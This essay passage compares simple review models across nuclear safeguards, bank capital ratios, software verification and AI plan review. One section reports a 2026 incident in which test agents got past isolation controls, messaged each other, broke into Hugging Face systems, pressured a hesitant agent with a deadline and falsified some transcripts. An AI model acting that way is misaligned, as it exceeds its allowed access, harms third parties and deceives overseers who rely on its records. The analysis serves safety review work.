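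Persuasion is similar, because a person who talks an official into moving money doesn't need money of their own. A reviewer who tracks everyone's resources might still notice the official's transfer, but one who tracks only the planner's resources would not. If a false belief leads people to refuse a vaccine, there may be no unusual transfer or access to notice.

These exceptions limit the bottleneck argument to harms that really do require a scarce resource. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case.

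### Accounting for plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium whatever its builder intends, and ordinary chemical processing neither creates nor destroys these materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can therefore look for missing material without predicting what a government will do. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the agency's analysis of possible routes to bomb material involves no judgement about a state's intentions.

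Operators divide their sites into areas and keep accounts for each one, which the agency's inspectors check. The central figure is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 592 kg at the end, its MUF is 8 kg. Most reactors use fuel in sealed, countable units, so their MUF should be exactly zero. In a plant that dissolves fuel or handles powder, every term contains measurement error, so a MUF of zero would be a coincidence.

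The IAEA judges these figures against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that in 1977 the agency's advisers proposed numbers for its detection goals as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

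Suppose a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The glossary gives 1% as the expected uncertainty in closing the balance at such a plant. That is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 1% is a standard deviation, so we can work out what inspectors would notice. Suppose they raise an alarm when the yearly MUF exceeds 132 kg, which is 1.645 standard deviations. An honest plant would then cause a false alarm in 5% of years. If somebody removes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the missing amount has to be about

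3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 263 kg,

or 33 significant quantities. (The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645, because the loss has to reach the alarm threshold and then exceed it by the same margin again.) Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a similar figure, 246 kg, that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant.

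The same 1% would be good enough at a plant that handled less than about 243 kg a year, since a loss of 8 kg would trigger an alarm at least 95% of the time. So whether this model is sufficient depends on how much the plant handles a year, even with the same equation and instruments.

Taking stock more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the large plant closed its balance every month, each balance would cover 667 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg. Someone who removed a little each month would be harder to catch. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and inspectors adding up the year's balances could detect a total loss of about 76 kg. If every month had the same calibration error, the errors would add up, and the smallest detectable loss would go back to 263 kg. These calculations ignore the difficulty of measuring material inside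 pipes and tanks while a plant is running.

Gaps in nuclear material accounts have been hard to explain. In 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount shipped there since 1977. It later attributed 147 kg to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. At a nearby fuel factory, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for grew to about 69 kg by 1994, probably because powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment before it could report less than 10 kg unaccounted for.

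A leak at the Thorp plant in England is a kind of natural experiment, since nobody was trying to hide the loss. A pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and about eight months passed before anyone noticed. But the plant's accounting staff found the first sign of trouble, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was arguing for stricter safeguards and had reason to emphasise failures. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, so somebody removing 8 kg of plutonium would have to get past those as well as the accounts.

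### What Iraq left out of the accounts

Even if inspectors did all of this accounting perfectly and every account balanced, they could still miss a weapons programme, because the material balance equation covers only declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium at sites it had never declared.

The IAEA says the lesson was that inspectors, who had concentrated on whether a country's declarations were correct, also needed to check whether they were complete. In 1993 the agency began a programme to get better at this, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts the protocol gives inspectors more information about its nuclear industry and access to more places. The agency also began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one facility at a time.

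Under the new system, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use if it finds no sign of diversion, undeclared production at declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. This conclusion can be wrong if inspectors miss something. Lyman reports that the agency's director of safeguards conceded that the additional powers could not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity.

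Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can reduce inspections at some declared facilities. Lyman objected that it should not neglect the accounting there, because a secret enrichment plant might run on uranium diverted from a declared one. He seems right, because accounting and searching the country for hidden sites each cover part of what the other misses. Searching helps to find the sites, and accounting makes them harder to supply.

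### Two ways to measure a bank's safety

Plutonium has the same mass whatever its owner intends, but a bank can change the riskiness of its assets without changing their total. Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They measure it in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

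risk-weighted ratio = capital / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Each A is the amount of one kind of asset, and each w is a weight meant to reflect that kind's risk. The leverage ratio leaves out this detail.

The extra detail helps only if the weights are right. Suppose bank A has £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets, made up of £80 billion of securities weighted at 0.2 and £20 billion of loans weighted at 1. Bank B has £8 billion of capital and £100 billion of loans weighted at 1. Bank A looks safer on the risk-weighted ratio, at 11% compared with 8% for bank B, but less safe on the leverage ratio, at 4% compared with 8%. If bank A's securities lose 5% of their value, it has no capital left. If all of bank B's loans lose 5%, it still has £3 billion.

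Something like this happened in the financial crisis that began in 2007. According to *Bank Leverage Ratios, Risk and Competition*, banks with low leverage ratios were often in severe difficulty even though their risk-adjusted capital was high. In *The dog and the frisbee*, two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), found that among large international banks, the simple leverage ratio separated the failures from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee by following a simple rule of thumb, without solving the equations for its flight.

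Later work supports the finding for large banks but not for all banks. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted failure better than more complex ones among large banks in several countries. Their simulations suggest that simple methods do better when there are few data to learn from and extreme losses are relatively common. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and also found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, but both ratios mattered for smaller banks. Estrella and colleagues had earlier studied American bank failures around 1990. They found that the two ratios predicted failure about equally well up to two years ahead and that the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods.

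The leverage ratio may also have done better in the crisis partly because most banks had much less reason to manipulate it. International rules had set a minimum for the risk-weighted ratio since the late 1980s, and banks had learned to meet it by moving into assets with low weights. Most countries had no minimum for the leverage ratio. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, the leverage ratio might not keep its good record once regulators acted on it.

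Critics of the leverage ratio made this point, pointing out that a bank just meeting the minimum can swap safe assets for riskier, more profitable ones without raising capital, because the ratio treats them alike. Grill, Lang and Smith examined this argument in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, using a theoretical model and data on a large sample of banks in the European Union. They found that banks take slightly more risk when the leverage ratio constrains them, but that the additional capital more than makes up for it. They estimated that a leverage requirement would significantly reduce a highly leveraged bank's probability of failure.

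Basel III, the international rules that followed the crisis, uses both ratios. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare this to packing for a ski trip, where a coat, sunscreen and a helmet protect against different dangers. Suppose a bank must hold capital of at least 4% of its assets and at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If its average risk weight is w, the capital it needs as a share of total assets is

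the larger of 4% and 10% × w.

The requirements are equal when w is 0.4. A bank with an average weight of 0.2 can take more risk without raising capital until the average reaches 0.4. Above that, the risk-weighted requirement makes it raise more. Using both ratios therefore limits how far a bank can exploit either one. It can still choose assets that are riskier than their weights suggest, but the leverage ratio requires it to hold some capital to absorb the losses.

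### When an isolated system was not isolated

Reviewers of computer systems often use an even simpler model, which is that the system is isolated. If this is true, a program can affect the outside world only through results that people decide to take out. In the notation used earlier for screening off,

P(outside | activity inside, released results) = P(outside | released results).

The reviewer can then ignore everything that happens inside, however complicated. When many programs run at once, reviewers often assume the programs are also isolated from one another, so none can use what another has found.

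In July 2026, OpenAI was relying on isolation while it tested how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to the incident report OpenAI published that August, the controls were supposed to prevent uncontrolled internet access, though some tasks had limited exceptions, such as for installing software. The agents, each an AI model working on its own task, were also supposed to be unable to communicate with one another.

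Neither assumption held. Agents got around the controls, exchanged information and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored their answers.

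The failure of isolation between agents may have mattered as much as the failure of the outer boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out by itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. An average of 1.2 agents get out if they are isolated from one another, but if they can communicate, the first success may be enough for all 1,200. A reviewer who had tested agents one at a time could have correctly estimated the chance of a single agent escaping and missed the risk of the others following. The two barriers were also less independent than they looked, because both relied on the same internal service.

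In one respect, the incident supports the case for tracking resources. The agents had different tasks, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some of them as pursuing access, credentials and information that would be useful to the whole group. This is the kind of convergence we would expect from Turner and colleagues' theorem. It is weak evidence about AI systems in general, since the agents ran on a few closely related models and many were stuck on similar problems. But it suggests that access was worth tracking. The test scores would have been much less informative because, according to OpenAI, the agents' efforts did not improve them.

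OpenAI was tracking access and had several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, people investigating an outage found that agents had compromised an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the response did not yet know how significant the communication between agents was. They treated the problem as a fault to repair, but it was also evidence that the assumption that the system was isolated was wrong.

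The incident also includes a small example of harm by persuasion. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, so one could manipulate another into doing things it was not supposed to do. Limiting one agent's access gives less protection if that agent can persuade another to act for it.

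Records of what a system did can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. Their account is limited because they spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

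### Matching the repair to the failure

In Iraq, the important activity took place outside what inspectors measured, so better scales at the declared sites would not have helped. Inspectors needed evidence that didn't depend on Iraq's declarations. Someone reviewing an AI developer could look for similar evidence by comparing the total electricity its data centres use with the amount its declared projects should need. Banks can also move risk outside what is measured by placing it in arrangements that don't count towards their reported assets.

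At a large reprocessing plant, the measurement error is bigger than the smallest loss that matters. A reviewer can check for this problem in advance by multiplying the standard deviation of the error by 3.29 and comparing the result with that loss. If an organisation spends £500 million a month and the error in its accounts has a standard deviation of 1%, a reviewer who looks only at the monthly total can't reliably notice a diversion of less than about £16 million. More precise records or smaller accounting units can fix this, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction. Wrong risk weights are a measurement error that is harder to fix, because banks can seek out the assets whose weights are too low.

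At OpenAI, the boundary itself did not hold. More precise measurement of the released results would have missed the problem, and so would a complete list of the tests in progress. If a system is harmless as long as it stays isolated, the whole risk is

P(harm) = P(isolation fails) × P(harm | isolation fails).

A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence about the first factor, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break the isolation or verification of the software that enforces it. A second barrier helps most if it fails independently of the first. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, both fail together once in 10,000 times when they are independent, but up to once in 100 when they depend on the same component.

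## How do engineers make simple models safe to rely on?

Unlike the models that doctors and economists use, OpenAI's isolation assumption was something engineers had tried to make true by how they built the test system. Their attempt failed, but many similar attempts succeed. When a simple model describes a machine badly, an engineer can often change the machine until the model fits. A reviewer who can set conditions on a plan can often do the same by requiring changes to the plan.

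### Changing the system to fit the model

Digital electronics is probably the most successful example. The voltage on a wire can take any value, and heat, neighbouring wires and manufacturing flaws all disturb it slightly, yet programmers treat the wire as carrying either a 0 or a 1. In one long-established family of 5-volt chips, a component sending a 0 must keep its output at or below 0.4 volts, and the receiving component must read anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. To send a 1, the component must output at least 2.4 volts, and the receiver must read anything from 2.0 volts up as a 1. The 0.4-volt gap in each case is the noise margin, and disturbances smaller than this don't change the bit received.

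Each component also sends out a fresh signal within the limits, so small errors don't build up. If every component instead passed on the voltage it received with an error of 0.01 volts in the same direction, the error would reach the full 5 volts after 500 components. With the margins in place, an engineer who knows the bit can predict what the next component will do without knowing the exact voltage.

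The drawbacks are that the chip can't use voltages between 0.8 and 2.0 for anything, restoring each signal takes power, and the circuit has to wait for signals to settle, usually by following a clock. Thompson's evolved circuit had neither a clock nor a rule against in-between voltages, and nobody could predict its behaviour from the wiring diagram.

Engineers who design bridges and aircraft use a safety factor, which is the calculated strength of a structure divided by the load they expect it to carry. With a factor of 2, a beam holds even if the steel is 20% weaker than specified and the load is 50% heavier than expected, because the beam can still carry 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times the expected load. The engineer doesn't have to know why the steel is weak or the load is heavy. A larger factor requires more material, which adds weight. Aircraft designers commonly use a factor of only 1.5, because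 a heavier aircraft can carry less, and they compensate with more testing and inspection.

A safety factor protects only against errors in the quantities the engineer calculated. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could withstand the steady pressure of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it in 1940. That wind, of about 40 miles an hour, made the deck twist, and the twisting grew until the deck broke up. The designers had left this effect out of their calculations.

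An enforced interface limits what a system can do by making every action of a certain kind pass through a check. Suppose staff can take money from an account only through a program that refuses to pay out more than £10,000 a day. At most £300,000 can then leave in thirty days, whatever the staff are planning. Similarly, a computer's processor checks each memory access and blocks any outside the area assigned to the program, so an engineer can tell whether a faulty game could corrupt the accounts without reading the game's code. Such checks slow things down and block some legitimate actions, such as an urgent £12,000 repair.

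An interface can't protect against effects that bypass it. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change bits in memory it had no permission to use. The program repeatedly accessed neighbouring rows, which disturbed the electrical charge in the cells next to them. Every access passed the permission check, and the disturbance exceeded the noise margins that the chips' designers had allowed.

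Someone reviewing a plan for the fleet of plants can use the same approach. Unlike a forecaster, who has to hope that the mix of stable and fragile plants stays the same, a reviewer can refuse any plan that doesn't keep the maintenance crews at work. "Running or failed" then remains a good enough description for the plans that pass, but the operator gives up whatever it could safely have saved on maintenance.

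### A bound for a reservoir

Engineers can also calculate a limit on how badly the system could behave, without changing it. This limit is a sound bound if it holds for every fine detail that the model's stated assumptions allow.

Take a reservoir where the inflow is anywhere between 0 and 5 units an hour and the operator releases water at full capacity whenever there is a risk of flooding. Nothing else is known about the inflow. If the outflow capacity is c units an hour, then over T hours

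rise in level ≤ T × (5 − c) if c is less than 5, and the level cannot rise at all if c is 5 or more.

With a capacity of 6, the level cannot rise however the inflow varies, so the reviewer doesn't need a weather forecast. With a capacity of 4, the level in the model could rise by 10 units in ten hours. If the reservoir has room for only 8 more units, the model raises an alarm.

The alarm may be false. If the inflow stays at 3 units an hour, the level falls. But the inflow could stay at 5, and the model doesn't distinguish the two cases. A forecaster who knew that the inflow averaged 2.5 would predict a falling level and would usually be right. That forecast wouldn't help in a storm, or if someone upstream were choosing when to release water. The bound covers both situations, as long as the inflow can't exceed 5.

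One more fact about the river may settle whether the water fits. Suppose the river can't deliver more than 35 units in any ten hours. The worst case is then seven hours at the full rate of 5, which raises the level by 7 units. That much water fits, so the alarm goes away.

The calculation cannot show whether its assumption about inflow is wrong. With a capacity of 6, an inflow of 7 still raises the level by one unit an hour. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the inflow assumption, as with the risk estimates that Ord and colleagues examined.

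### Abstract interpretation and the Airbus programs

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave a general theory of how to apply this reasoning to software. An analyser works through a program using a simplified description of all the numbers that might occur, such as a range, instead of running it on particular numbers. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15, so the program can safely divide by x + 5 because it is never zero. One pass covers every possible value of x, which testing individual values could never do if x were a decimal number.

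Ranges can be too crude to show that a program is safe. If a program copies x into z and later divides by x − z + 1, the true divisor is always 1. But the ranges alone put it between −9 and 11, which includes zero, so the analyser raises a false alarm. Some false alarms are unavoidable in general, because mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no mechanical method can correctly answer every question of this kind about every program. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes an analyser designed around this limit. It reports every possible error of the kinds it covers, but occasionally also reports errors that can't happen.

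Those errors are run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list or producing a number too large to store. A number too large to store led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5 rocket (IEEE CSS, 2019). The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept that number small enough to store.

In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes and raised no false alarms. IEEE CSS reports that Astrée later analysed control code for the A380 in 14 hours, again without a false alarm. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) lists three programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines that it analysed without false alarms. The largest took just under twelve hours.

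Zero false alarms is a remarkable result, because general-purpose analysers typically raise them on about 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure. Even a 1% rate would mean a thousand false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

The bounds behind these results are often loose. In one of Cousot and colleagues' examples, a program's output follows an input between −128 and 128 but can change by at most 16 at each step. The output also stays within that range. An analyser that tracks each variable's range separately can't prove this, because those ranges alone don't rule out that an output of 128 might rise to 144, then 160, and so on. Astrée also tracks sums and differences of pairs of variables, and bounds the output between −261 and 261. This is about twice as wide as the actual range but tight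 enough to rule out an overflow. Someone reviewing an AI system's plan likewise needs a bound only tight enough to reach a decision.

### How Airbus got to zero alarms

Astrée succeeded partly because the programs suited the analyser. It doesn't handle programs that request new memory while running or whose functions call themselves without limit, but guidelines for safety-critical control software discourage both practices anyway. Its designers also gave it special methods for the calculations that flight-control code performs, such as smoothing a sensor signal. So Astrée succeeded partly for the same reason that noise margins and enforced interfaces work, which is that people built a system that a simple model could describe.

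In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe the rest of the work at Airbus, where both were engineers. The first run on a program of about 200,000 lines, with more than 10,000 global variables, produced 467 alarms. One operation, which the program used repeatedly, made Astrée calculate too wide a range for a number, by a factor of 200 in one place and even more in the next. Astrée's developers added a setting that fixed this, and 327 alarms remained. The engineers then told Astrée to analyse the entries of certain tables one at a time instead of all together, which reduced the alarms to 11.

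One of the eleven remaining alarms pointed to a real fault. The program checked that two input values were large enough and then divided by their sum, but the inputs could change between the check and the division. Although 456 alarms had already proved false, the engineers investigated every remaining one and eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

Another reason to investigate every alarm is that one unresolved alarm can hide others. After raising an alarm, Astrée continues as if the error had not occurred, because a program's behaviour after such an error is undefined. Everything it concludes about later steps therefore depends on that error never happening. Similarly, if a reviewer let one doubtful step in a plan pass, their approval of the later steps would depend on that step being sound.

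The proofs also depend on facts that people supply, such as the range of each sensor. In one of Cousot and colleagues' examples, rounding errors let a value that should stay within ±20 grow very slightly at each tick of the program's clock. Its size is at most about

20 × 1.00000011921^n

after n ticks. Users had promised that the program would run for no more than 3.6 million ticks, so the bound is 30.7. If somebody left the program running ten times as long, the formula would give about 1,460.

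Flight-control programs that run in a fixed, repeating cycle turned out to be easier to analyse than programs whose parts run at the same time and can interrupt one another. Astrée's developers later began work on AstréeA for the harder kind. ANR's *INS*, a page from the French research funder, reports that after four years AstréeA could analyse an Airbus example of 1.6 million lines, "albeit with many alarms". Neither analyser shows that a program flies the aircraft correctly, because a program can be free of run-time errors and still steer the wrong way.

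### Adding detail only where it is needed

The Airbus engineers decided by hand where to make the analysis more precise. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated that decision for another kind of check. The method starts with a coarse model and adds detail only where the model shows a failure that can't happen in the real system.

One example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The task is to prove that it always returns to red. The coarse model merges green and yellow into one group, "go", and allows a move between groups if any state in the first can change to any state in the second. Since green can change to yellow, "go" can be followed by "go". The model can do anything the real light can do, so if the model always returned to red, the real light would too.

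The method then checks the coarse model. In this example the check fails, because the model permits the sequence red, go, go, go and so on forever. To find out whether this failure is real, the method traces the sequence in the detailed system. Red is followed by green and then yellow, but yellow can only turn to red, so the third "go" has no counterpart and the failure is false. The method therefore splits "go", the merged state where the sequence broke down, into green and yellow, and checks again. This time the proof succeeds. If the detailed system could have followed the whole sequence, the method would have reported a genuine fault and stopped.

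Splitting "go" restores the whole traffic light, so the refined model is no smaller than the original. On large systems, it can be considerably smaller. Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, which was too large for the two existing tools they tried. Their program simplified 144 of the variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error in the design.

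The first coarse model groups situations according to the comparisons that the program makes. For example, two numbers that can each be 0, 1 or 2 have nine combinations, but five groups are enough if the program only checks whether the numbers are equal, whether the first is smaller and whether the second is 2. A reviewer could choose tracked variables in a similar way, by asking which conditions the steps of the plan depend on.

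For the fleet of plants, refinement might work as follows. The reviewer accepts failure rates up to 0.05 and knows only that no plant fails with probability above 0.2, so every plan fails the first check. The reviewer then finds that the bad case requires most of the plants to become fragile, and that a plan rules this out if it keeps the crews at work and the fragile share below 10%. Once the reviewer adds the fragile share as a tracked variable, the bound for that plan falls to 0.0209 and it passes. A plan that cancels maintenance still fails, because it could let most of the plants become fragile.

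This depends on starting with a bound rather than an average. The original coarse model of the plants used an average failure rate of 0.011, so the plan to cancel maintenance would have passed at once and the reviewer would have had no reason to add detail.

Even with a sound starting point, refinement has limits. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest refinement that removes a false failure is computationally very hard, so they settle for one that is good enough. Cousot and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty, using code that smooths a signal, in which two related numbers spiral inwards over time. If you draw a box around their possible values, each step turns it slightly and a corner sticks out, so no box is ever a valid bound. An ellipse is, but a refinement method that keeps adjusting boxes would have to switch to ellipses, and the failed boxes give little hint of that.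 Reviewers may face the same difficulty if the plan's danger depends on a quantity that none of them has thought of.

### Where the bugs in proven software were

A stronger kind of verification proves that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with such proofs. Each program keeps copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when messages go missing or servers crash. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and testing.

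| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proven protocols | 0 | None |
| Code connecting them to the network, disk and other resources | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out a duplicated request twice and still pass |

The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence in favour of proofs, because the protocols are notoriously hard to get right and Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature systems without proofs contain many such bugs. The other bugs came from false assumptions about things the proofs did not cover. Verdi's proof, for example, relied on the assumption that a computer that crashed while writing to disk would never leave half an entry behind. In another case, the code was generated from the proven part,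 but the proof did not cover memory use, and the server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

To demonstrate one of the specification bugs, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against duplicated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not set out to prove this protection. That may be right, but someone relying on the word "verified" could easily have expected the proof to cover it.

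The connecting code, specifications and supporting scripts came to only a few hundred lines in a typical system, so people can examine them closely. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One test damages a program to see whether the specification catches the damage. A reviewer could test tracked variables in a similar way, by writing a few plans that everyone agrees are terrible and checking that the coarse model rejects them. The plan to cancel maintenance would have exposed the fault in "running or failed".

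All three were research prototypes, and the search focused on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere. But a later case, in which AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs, fits the pattern.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving software correct was the effort required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions and has a proof that it does so correctly, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) found considerable disagreement about whether such proofs were practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Some companies do use them. For example, an Amazon service has a component that adds random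 noise to data to protect privacy, and the component's proof, written in the Lean proof language, runs to more than 12,000 lines (Lean, 2026). Users still have to trust the program that turns the proven version into the one Amazon runs.

Since late 2025, AI agents have greatly reduced the human work needed to produce proofs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of the proof language F*, reports that agents wrote a memory manager for the programming language OCaml and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. Each came to more than 100,000 lines, including proofs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct. People solved six of the hardest in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. The company estimates that doing all the work by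 hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. Both reports come from groups with a stake in the technology, but a proof checker can verify the proofs regardless of who wrote them.

Translation is unusually well suited to verification, because the new version only has to match the old one, and Theorem Labs could generate that requirement automatically. In most tasks, somebody has to state what the program should do. *VeriBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on verified code, found that stating the right theorem limited them at least as much as proving it. The F* developers warn that agents can produce far more than people can review, and that someone still has to check that "what is proven matches what is intended".

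Writing a program is still easier than proving it correct. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, February 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents had written in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was formally verifying. De Moura has a stake in verification as chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, but Yao (2026) also writes, in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, that verified code is still expensive enough to be rare in production.

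The later case is lean-zip, a program for compressing files that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the theorems so that another AI agent wouldn't know the program had been verified, then had that agent attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on damaged and hostile inputs.

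It found no memory faults in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the file's header gave the size of its data as several exabytes, because nobody had proved anything about the code that reads headers. It also found a fault in the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. When a program requested almost the largest possible amount of memory, this software added 24 bytes to the request and the total wrapped round to a tiny number, like a car's mileage counter passing 99,999. Data could then overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

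The main theorem also doesn't show that the program makes files smaller, since it would be true of a program that returned every file unchanged. Lean-zip has other proofs about the compression method itself, but a reviewer couldn't learn that from the main theorem alone.

### Plans in the open world

Flight-control software runs on known machines, the definition of C determines what counts as a run-time error, and sensor makers know what range their sensors can report. Designs for guaranteed safe AI would apply similar methods to plans that affect hospitals, markets or whole countries, where nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. Even for the reservoir, the list might include a jammed gate, a landslide, a cracked dam and an operator who has been told to keep the gate shut, none of which the bound on inflow covers.

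The reviewer can add assumptions to cover what the model leaves out, but each one might be false. If a bound rests on 20 assumptions, each with a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%. A checked proof rules out errors in the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion, but those may not be the main source of error for plans in the open world.

Making the assumptions more cautious leads to the opposite problem, which is rejecting useful plans. Suppose a plan has an expected benefit of 10, and 20 uncertain factors can each raise or lower the result by up to 1. If every factor goes as badly as possible, the plan does net harm of 10, so a reviewer who requires a guarantee of no net harm must reject it. But if the factors are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, the chance of any net harm is less than 1 in 10,000. A reviewer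 who applied this rule to everything would reject nearly every useful plan, even though doing nothing also has risks.

Whether the rule is too strict depends on what determines the 20 factors. Weather and chance seldom push them all in the same direction, but a hostile planner that controlled them would, and the worst case would then be the likely one. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to use worst-case bounds for the factors the planner can influence and probabilities for the rest, though with an unfamiliar plan it may be hard to tell which factors the planner can influence.

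Refinement is also harder outside software. Clarke and colleagues could test a suspected failure against a complete description of the chip. Nobody has such a description of a city, so a reviewer must judge whether an alarm is false using experts, experiments or the planner's own more detailed model. If the planner supplies false evidence, the reviewer may dismiss a real alarm. Reviewers should dismiss alarms only on evidence they can check independently.

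Enforcement transfers better because it doesn't require the reviewer to understand everything else about the world. A reviewer can insist that a plan's payments go through an account with a daily limit, or that a pump controller physically can't exceed a safe speed. Each measure limits only one route to harm. These measures are most useful when the limit is physical or when someone independent of the planner maintains it.

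Bounds are also more useful over short periods. With an outflow capacity of 4 and room for 8 more units, the reviewer had to reject a ten-hour plan for the reservoir. But the level can rise by at most 1 unit an hour. If the operator measures it every hour and can shut off the inflow within an hour, the reviewer can approve the plan on condition that the operator shuts off the inflow as soon as a reading shows a rise of 6 units or more. In the worst case, one reading is just under 6, the next is just under 7, and the level rises by almost 1 more before the inflow stops, so the total stays below 8 and the water still fits. The plan would usually run to the end, since the inflow would seldom stay near its maximum. This method works for harms that build up gradually and that people can measure and stop. It would not help with a plan to publish a dangerous secret, because all the damage happens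 in the first step.

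## Which variables have AI safety proposals asked reviewers to track?

AI safety researchers have mostly worried about plans for which nobody knows in advance which variables matter, unlike a plan for running a reservoir, where everyone knows the water level matters. Their proposals range from tracking billions of facts about the world to tracking a single number that describes the planner.

### A wish that tracks one distance

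The standard warning about tracking too little is a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save their mother from a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner has it favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, which increases her distance from the centre but doesn't save her.

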